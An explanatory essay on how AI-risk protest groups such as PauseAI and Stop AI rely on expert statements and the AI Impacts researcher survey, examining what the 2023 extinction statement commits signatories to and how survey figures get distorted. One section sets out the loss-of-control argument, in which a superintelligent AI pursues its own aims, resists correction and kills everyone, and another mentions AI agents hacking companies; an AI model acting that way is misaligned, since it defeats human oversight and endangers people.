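# Expert statements and surveys as authority for AI risk activists

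## Who are the AI protesters, and why do they rely on expert opinion?

Organised protest against advanced artificial intelligence began in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The protesters, mostly volunteers, want governments or AI companies to halt work on the most capable systems. Their most serious concern is that these systems might kill everyone. No formal scientific review has settled how likely that is, so the protesters rely on expert opinion. They cite a one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of AI scientists and several company heads signed in 2023, surveys of AI researchers, and warnings from AI company employees and from the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

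### PauseAI and Stop AI

The larger of the two best-known groups is PauseAI. Joep Meindertsma, who ran a software firm, put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us* page. The group wants a pause in developing the most advanced AI systems until developers can show that they meet stated safety conditions. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, describe their goal as a binding treaty with verification and a standing body to enforce it. They wrote in 2026 that PauseAI had run for three years on less than $600,000, had enough money to last until October, and had thousands of supporters and volunteers and an organised presence in more than 15 countries. PauseAI US, led by Holly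 Elmore, is a separate organisation.

PauseAI forbids its volunteers to break the law, and Stop AI grew out of a disagreement over that rule. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, pushed for civil disobedience and launched Stop AI in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). "I kicked them out," Elmore told the magazine. Stop AI calls itself a non-violent civil resistance organisation. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than humans, whereas PauseAI wants a halt with conditions for ending it.

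Stop AI had four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers, apparently in early 2025, according to a count from The Register that Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* repeats. The group is best known for civil disobedience. Police arrested three members in February 2025 for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old who had helped to block an OpenAI entrance, began a 14-day jail sentence. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that the jury did not accept that her fear justified the offence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in late 2025, and callers then told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place, but no attack followed.

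Turnout at PauseAI's protests was very small at first. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, recalls that only he and one other man attended its first protest in 2023. In May 2024, TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) covered a London protest of about 20 people, one of a set of protests in thirteen countries. By PauseAI's own count, more than 300 people marched in London in February 2026.

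In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said he put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. Days later, campaigners stood outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Marching takes more effort than signing up, and far fewer people took part when PauseAI marched through London again on 21 November. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported hundreds of participants, while *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported around 1,000.

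Other organisations joined in that autumn. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, set for 20 October in the United States, had partners as varied as the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and National Nurses United. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. On 5 December, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and a newer group, Pull the Plug, led hundreds of people to Downing Street. Their complaints included the energy use of data centres.

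Protesters can make many of these complaints from their own experience, without relying on experts. Tara Steele, a freelance writer who joined the London protest of May 2024, told TIME that demand for her work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out, which she could tell from her own orders. The extinction claim is different because nobody has experienced anything like it.

### Why nobody can look up the answer

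The argument starts with AI companies' efforts to build systems that outperform people at nearly every task. If they continue, they may reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers do not fully understand how their present systems work inside, and they have no proven method for making a much more intelligent system do what they want. A superintelligence might therefore pursue its own aims and resist correction. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In the last step of the argument, such a system kills everyone, perhaps because people stand in its way. Louis Bergman, who flew from Philadelphia to a London protest in the summer of 2025, told Loubser, in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, that AI would "kill you and your kids and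 every single person you've ever met" unless governments regulated it.

Risk analysts usually estimate a probability in one of two ways. They can count past cases, as insurers do with car crashes. For rarer events, they can use a model that has been tested elsewhere. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers can date craters and calculate orbits, and the mechanics they use for orbits also predicts eclipses to the second. Neither method works for the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count, and the absence of past disasters is no reassurance. There is also no accepted model. Researchers disagree about every step of the argument, and no equation can calculate the chance of extinction from the facts about an AI system.

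Some evidence bears on the earlier steps. Foot partly links the surge in support for PauseAI to news stories about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacking into companies. Such an incident is evidence about whether present systems stay within their instructions, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do. The last step, from an uncontrolled system to the death of everyone, remains a matter of argument, so any percentage given for the whole chain is a judgement.

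Stop AI (2025) argues that no experiment could show that an AI smarter than all of humanity would stay safe forever, so nobody should ever build one. A sceptic can reply that no experiment has shown that such an AI would be lethal. The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof, which Stop AI places wholly on the developers because extinction is irreversible. That is a defensible position on how to act under uncertainty, but it depends on a judgement about who should bear a risk, which a survey of AI researchers cannot provide.

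### What climate protesters have

Extinction Rebellion's climate protesters can cite a consensus assessment, a formal review in which a field's experts agree on findings and on how confident they are in each. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces the best-known example. Governments and other organisations nominate scientists, and the panel publishes the names of those it selects. These scientists review the published research and answer comments on their drafts from other experts and from governments.

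The IPCC's conclusions are far more specific than a warning. In 2021 it estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. It gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, with "likely" defined as a probability of at least 66%, and expressed "high confidence" in that range. A protester who quotes this estimate doesn't have to judge which climate scientist is best, because the IPCC has already weighed their disagreements. A reader who doubts the result can trace it back to the studies.

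No assessment of that kind gives a figure for extinction from AI, though the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert review, comes closest in form. Lay protesters therefore have to rely on expert testimony. This isn't foolish, since patients rely on doctors in much the same way. But without such an assessment, protesters have to choose for themselves which experts to believe, find out how many disagree, and decide what a loosely worded warning commits its author to.

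Protesters often cite experts when reporters interview them. Steele told TIME that "Turing Award winners, highly cited AI researchers, and the CEOs" of the AI companies had said that AI could be extremely dangerous. (The Turing Award is the highest prize in computer science.) In Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026), a 33-year-old marcher who gave his name only as Chris admitted that his fears sounded like science fiction, then cited the many experts who warn that superintelligence could be a year or two away. Miller answered the suspicion that the September warnings were a marketing stunt by telling Foot that "many of the world's top scientists agree with this risk".

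TIME also reported that machine learning experts were "somewhat divided" over the danger. Hinton and Bengio, two of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, had said publicly that AI might cause human extinction. The third, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, staunchly disagreed and complained that people were exploiting fear of the technology.

PauseAI relies on experts partly by design. Da Rui and Fournes describe a division of labour in which Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell "supply the seed for the elite consensus", policy organisations brief politicians, and PauseAI shows those politicians that voters care. They also write that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options" and needs one clear demand. Their point is about policy, but campaigners face the same pressure to simplify evidence, because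 an estimate with a range and several conditions is hard to fit on a placard.

### Two press releases

Two documents show the groups' use of experts at its most deliberate, since press officers choose their words with more care than marchers do.

Stop AI issued the earlier one, a page of argument with footnotes, on 24 July 2025, the day before a protest outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. The group says 2,778 published AI researchers estimate a 19% chance that building AGI will cause human extinction. It adds that Hinton thinks AI is as likely as not to try to seize control of the world within five to twenty years, and it quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the worst case. Immediately after this, it calls for the permanent ban.

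PauseAI (2026) published the other on 28 February 2026, the day of its 300-person London march. PauseAI quotes Russell, whom it had met that week, as saying that most experts put the chance of extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. It adds that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a statement warning of a severe risk to humanity. Miller goes further and speaks of a "scientific consensus" that the systems these companies are racing to build could have catastrophic consequences.

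The phrase "scientific consensus" seems to conflict with what the group said earlier. In June 2023 PauseAI (2023) told journalists that AI safety researchers "have not reached a consensus" on the size of the extinction risk, and cited a survey with answers from 2% to 98% and an average of 30%. The two releases are strictly compatible, because the earlier one concerns the size of the risk and Miller claims only that catastrophe is possible. But hurried readers will probably miss the difference, and "scientific consensus" suggests a process like the IPCC's, which nobody had carried out.

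### Averages and p(doom)

With answers ranging from 2% to 98% and averaging 30%, the kind of average also matters. The median is the middle answer in order of size, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five researchers put the chance of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5%, but the mean is 20% because one very high answer pulls it up, even though the other four gave 10% or less. Both figures are correct. A campaigner who wants to alarm people will be drawn to the mean and a sceptic to the median, but neither should call their figure "what researchers think" without saying whether it is the mean or the median.

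People in the field often call a personal estimate of this sort a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term has no agreed definition, and speakers often don't say which catastrophe they mean or over what period. For example, the following three estimates are for different outcomes. Hubinger spoke of AI killing all humans within ten years. The figure that Stop AI takes from Hinton is for AI *trying* to take over, an attempt that might fail. On its social media page, Stop AI has also shared a news story in which Anthropic's chief executive gives 25% odds of AI going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction.

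### A test for fair restatement

A protester who repeats an expert's view can change it, so a fair restatement has to keep the source's wording (extinction, or something milder), its number, who gave the answer, and its conditions (the time frame and any events it depends on). An informed sceptic, someone who knows the source well and doubts that AI will kill everyone, should also accept the restatement as accurate.

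Hubinger's estimate shows how quickly such figures get distorted, in newspapers as much as on placards. IBTimes UK reported it as his personal belief, but the headline attributed a "10% chance of extinction" to "scientists", turning one person into a group and omitting the "more than" from his estimate. Foot wrote of a 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which is about four years away, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered ten. Foot may have merged it with another warning from the same fortnight, but either way, Foot's version is more frightening than Hubinger's.

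The test does not apply to protesters' own opinions. Miller can say, as he told Foot, that without a pause "10 per cent is somewhat optimistic", as long as he does not attribute that opinion to someone else. A claim about an expert's view can pass the test even if the expert is wrong, because the sceptic has to accept only that the expert holds the view. LeCun, for example, could agree that Hinton and Bengio have publicly warned of extinction, but not that the godfathers of deep learning have, because he is one of them and has given no such warning.

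## What did the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement agree to?

The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* agreed to only one 22-word sentence. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places this task alongside work on other dangers to whole societies, with pandemics and nuclear war as its examples. A non-profit in San Francisco, the Center for AI Safety, released the statement on 30 May 2023. PauseAI is referring to this statement when it tells journalists that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a warning about AI.

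### What the words commit a signatory to

Mitigating a risk means reducing it, which could involve research into controlling AI systems, safety tests, licences for developers or a treaty against building superintelligence. A chief executive who believes his company can build superintelligence safely can therefore sign the same statement as someone who believes nobody should try.

The phrase "risk of extinction" is the strongest part of the sentence because it names the worst possible outcome. Anyone who accepts the sentence as worded accepts that the risk is real, since there is no point in mitigating a risk of zero. But the sentence gives no probability, and signatories' own estimates vary widely. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists some of them. It is the companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence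 would kill everyone. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023. When an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, in 2011 about the chance of extinction from badly made AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the year after human-level AI arrives, and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. A much lower estimate would also be consistent with signing. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), which many people would consider reason enough to make the risk a priority.

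The phrase "from AI" doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called it ambiguous, though they thought it implied an AI system acting on its own rather than a person misusing one. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by Bengio, noted that several hundred researchers had signed "without explicitly referring to loss of control". The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drops that caveat and lists loss of control "among the concerns" that led people to sign. The newer wording is probably true of many signatories. Russell, for instance, warned of "a trajectory towards a loss of control" when he met PauseAI in 2026. But the 2023 statement doesn't give the signatories' motives, so its text can't confirm the claim.

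Readers disagreed about how much "a global priority" demands. Lazar and colleagues took it to mean one of humanity's most important and urgent problems, and they doubted that extinction from AI was one. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed, thought he was agreeing to much less. He recalled in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had wanted the world to spend as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar".

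The statement says that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but it doesn't rank the three. The Center for AI Safety itself blurred this on the day of release, when the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is a claim about the size of the danger. Hendrycks also went further when he spoke for himself, telling reporters for ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction". The statement does not use the word "serious".

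The statement contains no date or policy. Lazar and colleagues guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Schneier agreed, but someone who expected runaway AI within five years could also have signed.

### Why the Center kept it short

In a preamble, the Center explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that everyone else has it too. A researcher who privately worries about extinction may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, even if half their colleagues share the worry, and a public list of names makes it easier to speak. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry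 Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders and complained that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

A short text suits that purpose because fewer people will sign a text that makes more claims. Someone can agree that extinction is a risk without agreeing that companies should pause. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". Two months before the statement, another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, but few of them worked at the leading AI companies. The heads of three of those companies signed the extinction statement, probably in part because it did not oblige them to do anything.

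People also sign texts that they only partly agree with. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on a survey of the pause letter's earliest signatories, assumes that they had not all agreed with every line. The extinction statement is a single sentence, which leaves less to disagree with, but Schneier still disagreed with part of it. Two days after the release he wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had agreed with the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements. So not every signatory believed in the extinction risk, and nobody knows how many others read the sentence as he did.

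### Who signed

Roose reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety added names afterwards, and a week later it counted signatories from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia and India. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Russell and Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. The three company heads who signed were Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

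Many of the signatories are not AI specialists. The Center's website lists 30 of the first 50 names as "AI Scientists" and the other 20 as "Other Notable Figures", including Altman, Bill Gates, the environmentalist Bill McKibben and US congressman Ted Lieu. Hassabis and Amodei are listed as AI scientists but also head companies, so a campaigner who cites "AI scientists and company heads" is counting some people twice.

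The Center verified signatures by email or personal contact. This protects against forged names but could not have caught Schneier's misreading, because he did sign.

The list of signatories cannot show what share of AI researchers is worried. According to Roose, the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached several big AI companies, where some employees signed it. The organisers also set a minimum standard for whose names they would publish. The signatories were not a random sample, and the list does not record who declined. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 AI researchers signed out of a field of 30,000, and that all 300 meant it. The share of the field that agreed could still be anywhere from 1% to nearly 100%, because most of the others might never have seen the statement.

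Some prominent researchers disagreed. Yann LeCun did not sign, nor did any of Meta's leaders. Andrew Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that the signatories included scientists "who I really respect", but he headed his letter "I Don't Get It!"

A protester and an informed sceptic can still agree that hundreds of well-informed people, including some of the most accomplished in the field, publicly backed making it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. This refutes the claim that only cranks worry about it. A survey is needed to find out how common the worry is among researchers.

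### What critics said

Critics immediately complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. The editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a later journal article, quotes this advice and disputes it.

Lazar and colleagues based their objection on timing. If the signatories thought that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they wrote, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. They assumed that most signatories did not think so, and concluded that more urgent problems, such as inequality and threats to freedom, should come first. This argument is awkward for the companies, which carried on building. But a distant danger can still need early work if the remedy takes a long time to develop. The 2024 interim report left open whether solving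 the technical problems behind loss of control would take many years of preparation.

The Center replied that the two kinds of harm often have the same remedies. Its newsletter gave the example of a proposal to make developers legally liable for the harm their systems do, which came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's present effects on society. Such a law would apply to systems that infringe copyright and to systems that help people make chemical weapons.

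Later evidence supports the Center on part of this dispute. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI catastrophes, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. All of them then rated various outcomes of AI. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they rated as more likely than catastrophes. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the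 larger third experiment. The experiments measured only public opinion, and critics also feared that regulators would be distracted.

Other critics suspected the company signatories' motives. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Lazar and colleagues feared that company heads were proposing regulations that would entrench their own power. Altman had supported compulsory licences for makers of the largest models, but the statement does not mention licences, so this objection is to his policy rather than to the statement. Commercial interest also does not easily explain why Bengio and Russell, who are university professors, signed. The suspicion applies mainly to the three chief executives, who are the signatories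 PauseAI chose to cite.

### How campaigners use the statement

PauseAI correctly stated in the press release for its London march that the three had signed. Its phrase "severe risk to humanity" is basically fair and, if anything, milder than "extinction", though a sceptic might object that "severe" suggests a high probability. PauseAI did not claim that the three had endorsed a pause. The marchers were demanding that company heads do so publicly, which would have been pointless if the statement had already committed them to one.

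ControlAI, which campaigns for binding rules on dangerous AI, keeps a web page of quotations from prominent people. The sentence appears there as a separate personal remark by each of Altman, Hassabis, Gates and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. All four endorsed the words, but the Center wrote them, and a reader could easily mistake one shared text for four independent warnings. The page also quotes Elon Musk giving a 20% chance of "annihilation", so a hurried reader may attribute odds to the signatories that they never gave. ControlAI could prevent both mistakes by writing "signed" beside the sentence.

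ControlAI is more careful in its petition, which has more than 200,000 signatures. *Sign our open statement* begins by stating that scientists and chief executives "have warned that AI threatens human extinction", a reasonable summary of what most signatories of the 2023 statement presumably meant. The demand for binding rules that follows is in the first person, so it clearly comes from the petitioner.

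Yudkowsky and Soares's companion page is harder to judge. It quotes eleven researchers, nine of whom give some kind of figure, and accurately adds that all eleven signed the statement. But readers may well suppose that the hundreds of other signatories would give similar figures, and people who offer such figures in public are probably more worried than most. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares criticise the habit of trading p(doom) figures and do not vouch for the ones they print, yet they tell readers to treat the figures as experts reporting "a genuine emergency". Legg, who said "I don't know" before he guessed, was not reporting an emergency. The statement is a single sentence that gives no date, so it cannot show that the other signatories thought there was one.

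The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest beyond what the statement says. It cites the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed as support for a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend, poses a significant threat of catastrophe. But the signatories are not the whole field, and the sentence they signed does not mention misalignment.

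Sceptical journalists have exaggerated too. Popular Science wrote, in the same article that included Baker's criticism, that the signatories had proclaimed an "extinction crisis". Campaigners who want to cite signatories in support of a demand need a different text, such as the Future of Life Institute's later *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

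## How was the AI researcher survey behind the 5% figure done?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, got the 5% figure from a survey of AI researchers it ran in October 2023. It emailed about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 answered. At least half of those who gave a probability put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5% or more. Unlike the organisers of the 2023 extinction statement, AI Impacts contacted a defined group of people and counted those who did not reply, so its results can at least suggest how common the worry is.

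Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and people usually cite the 2023 round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of that round. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) made headlines in January 2024, and a peer-reviewed journal published the paper in October 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

### Recruiting the researchers

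AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI), where most machine learning research appears. It found email addresses for 20,066 of these people and wrote to them all, but 1,607 messages bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

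AI Impacts ran a small trial to decide whether to pay participants. It offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 gave even people with no interest in the subject a good reason to respond. AI Impacts also sent an advance notice and at least four reminders before it closed the survey on 24 October.

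AI Impacts described the topic to invitees only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, because an invitation that mentioned extinction might have attracted worried researchers and put off those who find the idea silly. The emails did link to earlier surveys and name some of the organisers and their institutions, so recipients could still have guessed more.

No participant saw every question. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts showed most questions to a random 5% to 50% of participants, so the number of people behind a figure is often far below 2,778. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, so the small numbers don't support some readers' conclusion that participants had skipped awkward questions. Because the assignment was random, each smaller group should resemble the whole, apart from chance variation.

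### Four questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts asked all participants about the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as the stage at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Participants had to assume that such machines would exist one day and divide a total probability of 100% among five possible effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

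Participants also received one of three versions of a more direct question. Every version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", or an extinction-level outcome for short. The versions differed in the cause or the period:

| Outcome and wording | Number who answered | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
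| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" effect, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction-level outcome from "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction-level outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction-level outcome from "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

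The means are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. Stop AI's 19% presumably comes from the 19.4% mean. Researchers also disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers to the "future AI advances" version spanned 19 percentage points.

When asked about AI's long-run effects, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Sceptics can also point to a question about why people worry about future AI risks. Of the 671 people who answered it, 55% said the concerns were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

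### How much the wording mattered

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded. AI Impacts tested for it by giving randomly chosen groups different wordings of the same question. Since the groups should be alike, any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording.

The extinction-level answers only partly passed this test. Grace and colleagues call them "mostly consistent", which is reasonable for the medians of 5%, 10% and 5%. But people asked about losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about future AI advances in general, with a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause an extinction-level outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, the usual measure of chance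 variation, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The much smaller 2022 survey had a similar gap. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version of the question. Perhaps naming a cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely.

There is a second mismatch, this time in answers from largely the same people. An extinction-level outcome would presumably count as extremely bad, so the mean probability for extremely bad outcomes should be at least as high, but it was only 9%. One possible reason is that participants had to make five numbers add up to 100%, which reminded them of the other ways things could go.

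Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. AI Impacts asked half of the participants how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how high the chance would be at dates 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. Both questions measure the same belief, so someone who thinks the chance will reach 50% in 17 years should put it a little over 50% at 20 years. But the group given probabilities forecast a 50% chance in 17 years, while the group given dates forecast it in 34. The widely reported forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 combines the two groups.

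An even larger gap appeared when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. Participants gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues found similar gaps in 2016 and 2022 and do not know what causes them.

These gaps suggest that many of the researchers had no settled forecast and worked out an answer on the spot, influenced by how the question was worded. Grace and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that if unimportant changes of wording change the answers a lot, even the average answer to a question is not an accurate guide. The doubling from 17 to 34 years was in timeline forecasts, and the median risk estimates changed less in absolute terms, from 5% to 10%. Still, the 5% figure is not precise enough to distinguish a 5% risk from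 one of 3% or 10%.

AI Impacts did not test the change of wording that might matter most, which is to give examples of unlikely events and ask for answers in the form "1 in X". In an earlier study, Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned college graduates this way, using examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. If AI researchers reacted similarly, the 5% figure would be far lower.

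Grace thinks they would not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, she argues that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have probably met such comparisons already, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. The first argument addresses careless typing, but not the possibility that people would change their minds after seeing the examples. The second is weakened by the possibility, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge, that people may think a lot about AI risk because it already worries them. No one has yet tried the lightning wording on AI researchers, so the question remains open.

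### The 85% who did not reply

About 85% of the people AI Impacts reached did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the true median for the field is lower than 5%. AI Impacts points out that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, though a normal rate can still produce a biased sample. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys, which suggested a rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited.

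Few unconcerned researchers can have given up when they reached the questions about extinction, because 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the direct question had been among the least worried. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction.

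AI Impacts also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. This probably made little difference to the 5% figure, since the median was the same in industry and academia, and women were only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. But such comparisons cannot detect every bias, because two professors of the same age, sex and nationality may differ in how much they fear AI, and this may determine which of them replies.

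Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that people with less email, and people "keen to have their voices heard", were more likely to answer, so the sample would lean towards junior researchers. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. But their opinions were similar, with 59% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all participants. The share was lower, at 48%, among participants with at least 20 years in their field.

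Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. The figures on seniority are not relevant to that complaint. The survey covered people who publish at the leading technical venues, and researchers who study AI's effects on society might have answered differently.

Grace's best evidence against a selection effect comes from participants who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts asked everyone how much they had thought about the social impacts of such machines, and only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median for an extinction-level outcome was still 5%. These people are very unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared extinction, so activists within the profession did not produce the 5%.

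This reply also shows that people who had barely thought about the question gave the same median as the whole group, while those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Many of the answers are therefore first impressions from people whose expertise is in related subjects, such as how to train a neural network. An informed sceptic can accept that 5% is representative of the field and still doubt that it is based on much knowledge.

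Selection could also make the risk estimates too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, plausibly because people who expect a technology to do great harm may be less likely to build a career on it. AI Impacts found one small bias of this kind. People in Asia were less likely to reply, and the median estimate for extinction-level outcomes was 10% among participants who took their first degree there, compared with 5% for North America and Europe.

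### Were the questions loaded?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that made participants assume high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher believes.

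That objection applies to the question about long-run effects, where the 5% is the chance of an extremely bad outcome *if* such machines exist. Someone who thinks they will probably never exist would give a lower overall figure. But the three direct versions mention only AI advances or AI systems, so a researcher who thought high-level machine intelligence impossible could answer 0%. The medians for those versions were no lower. Grace adds that half of the participants answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up.

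Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected to its "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The questions do not describe a chain of events leading to extinction. The version about losing control comes closest, and it received the highest estimates, so a more specific question would not necessarily have received lower ones.

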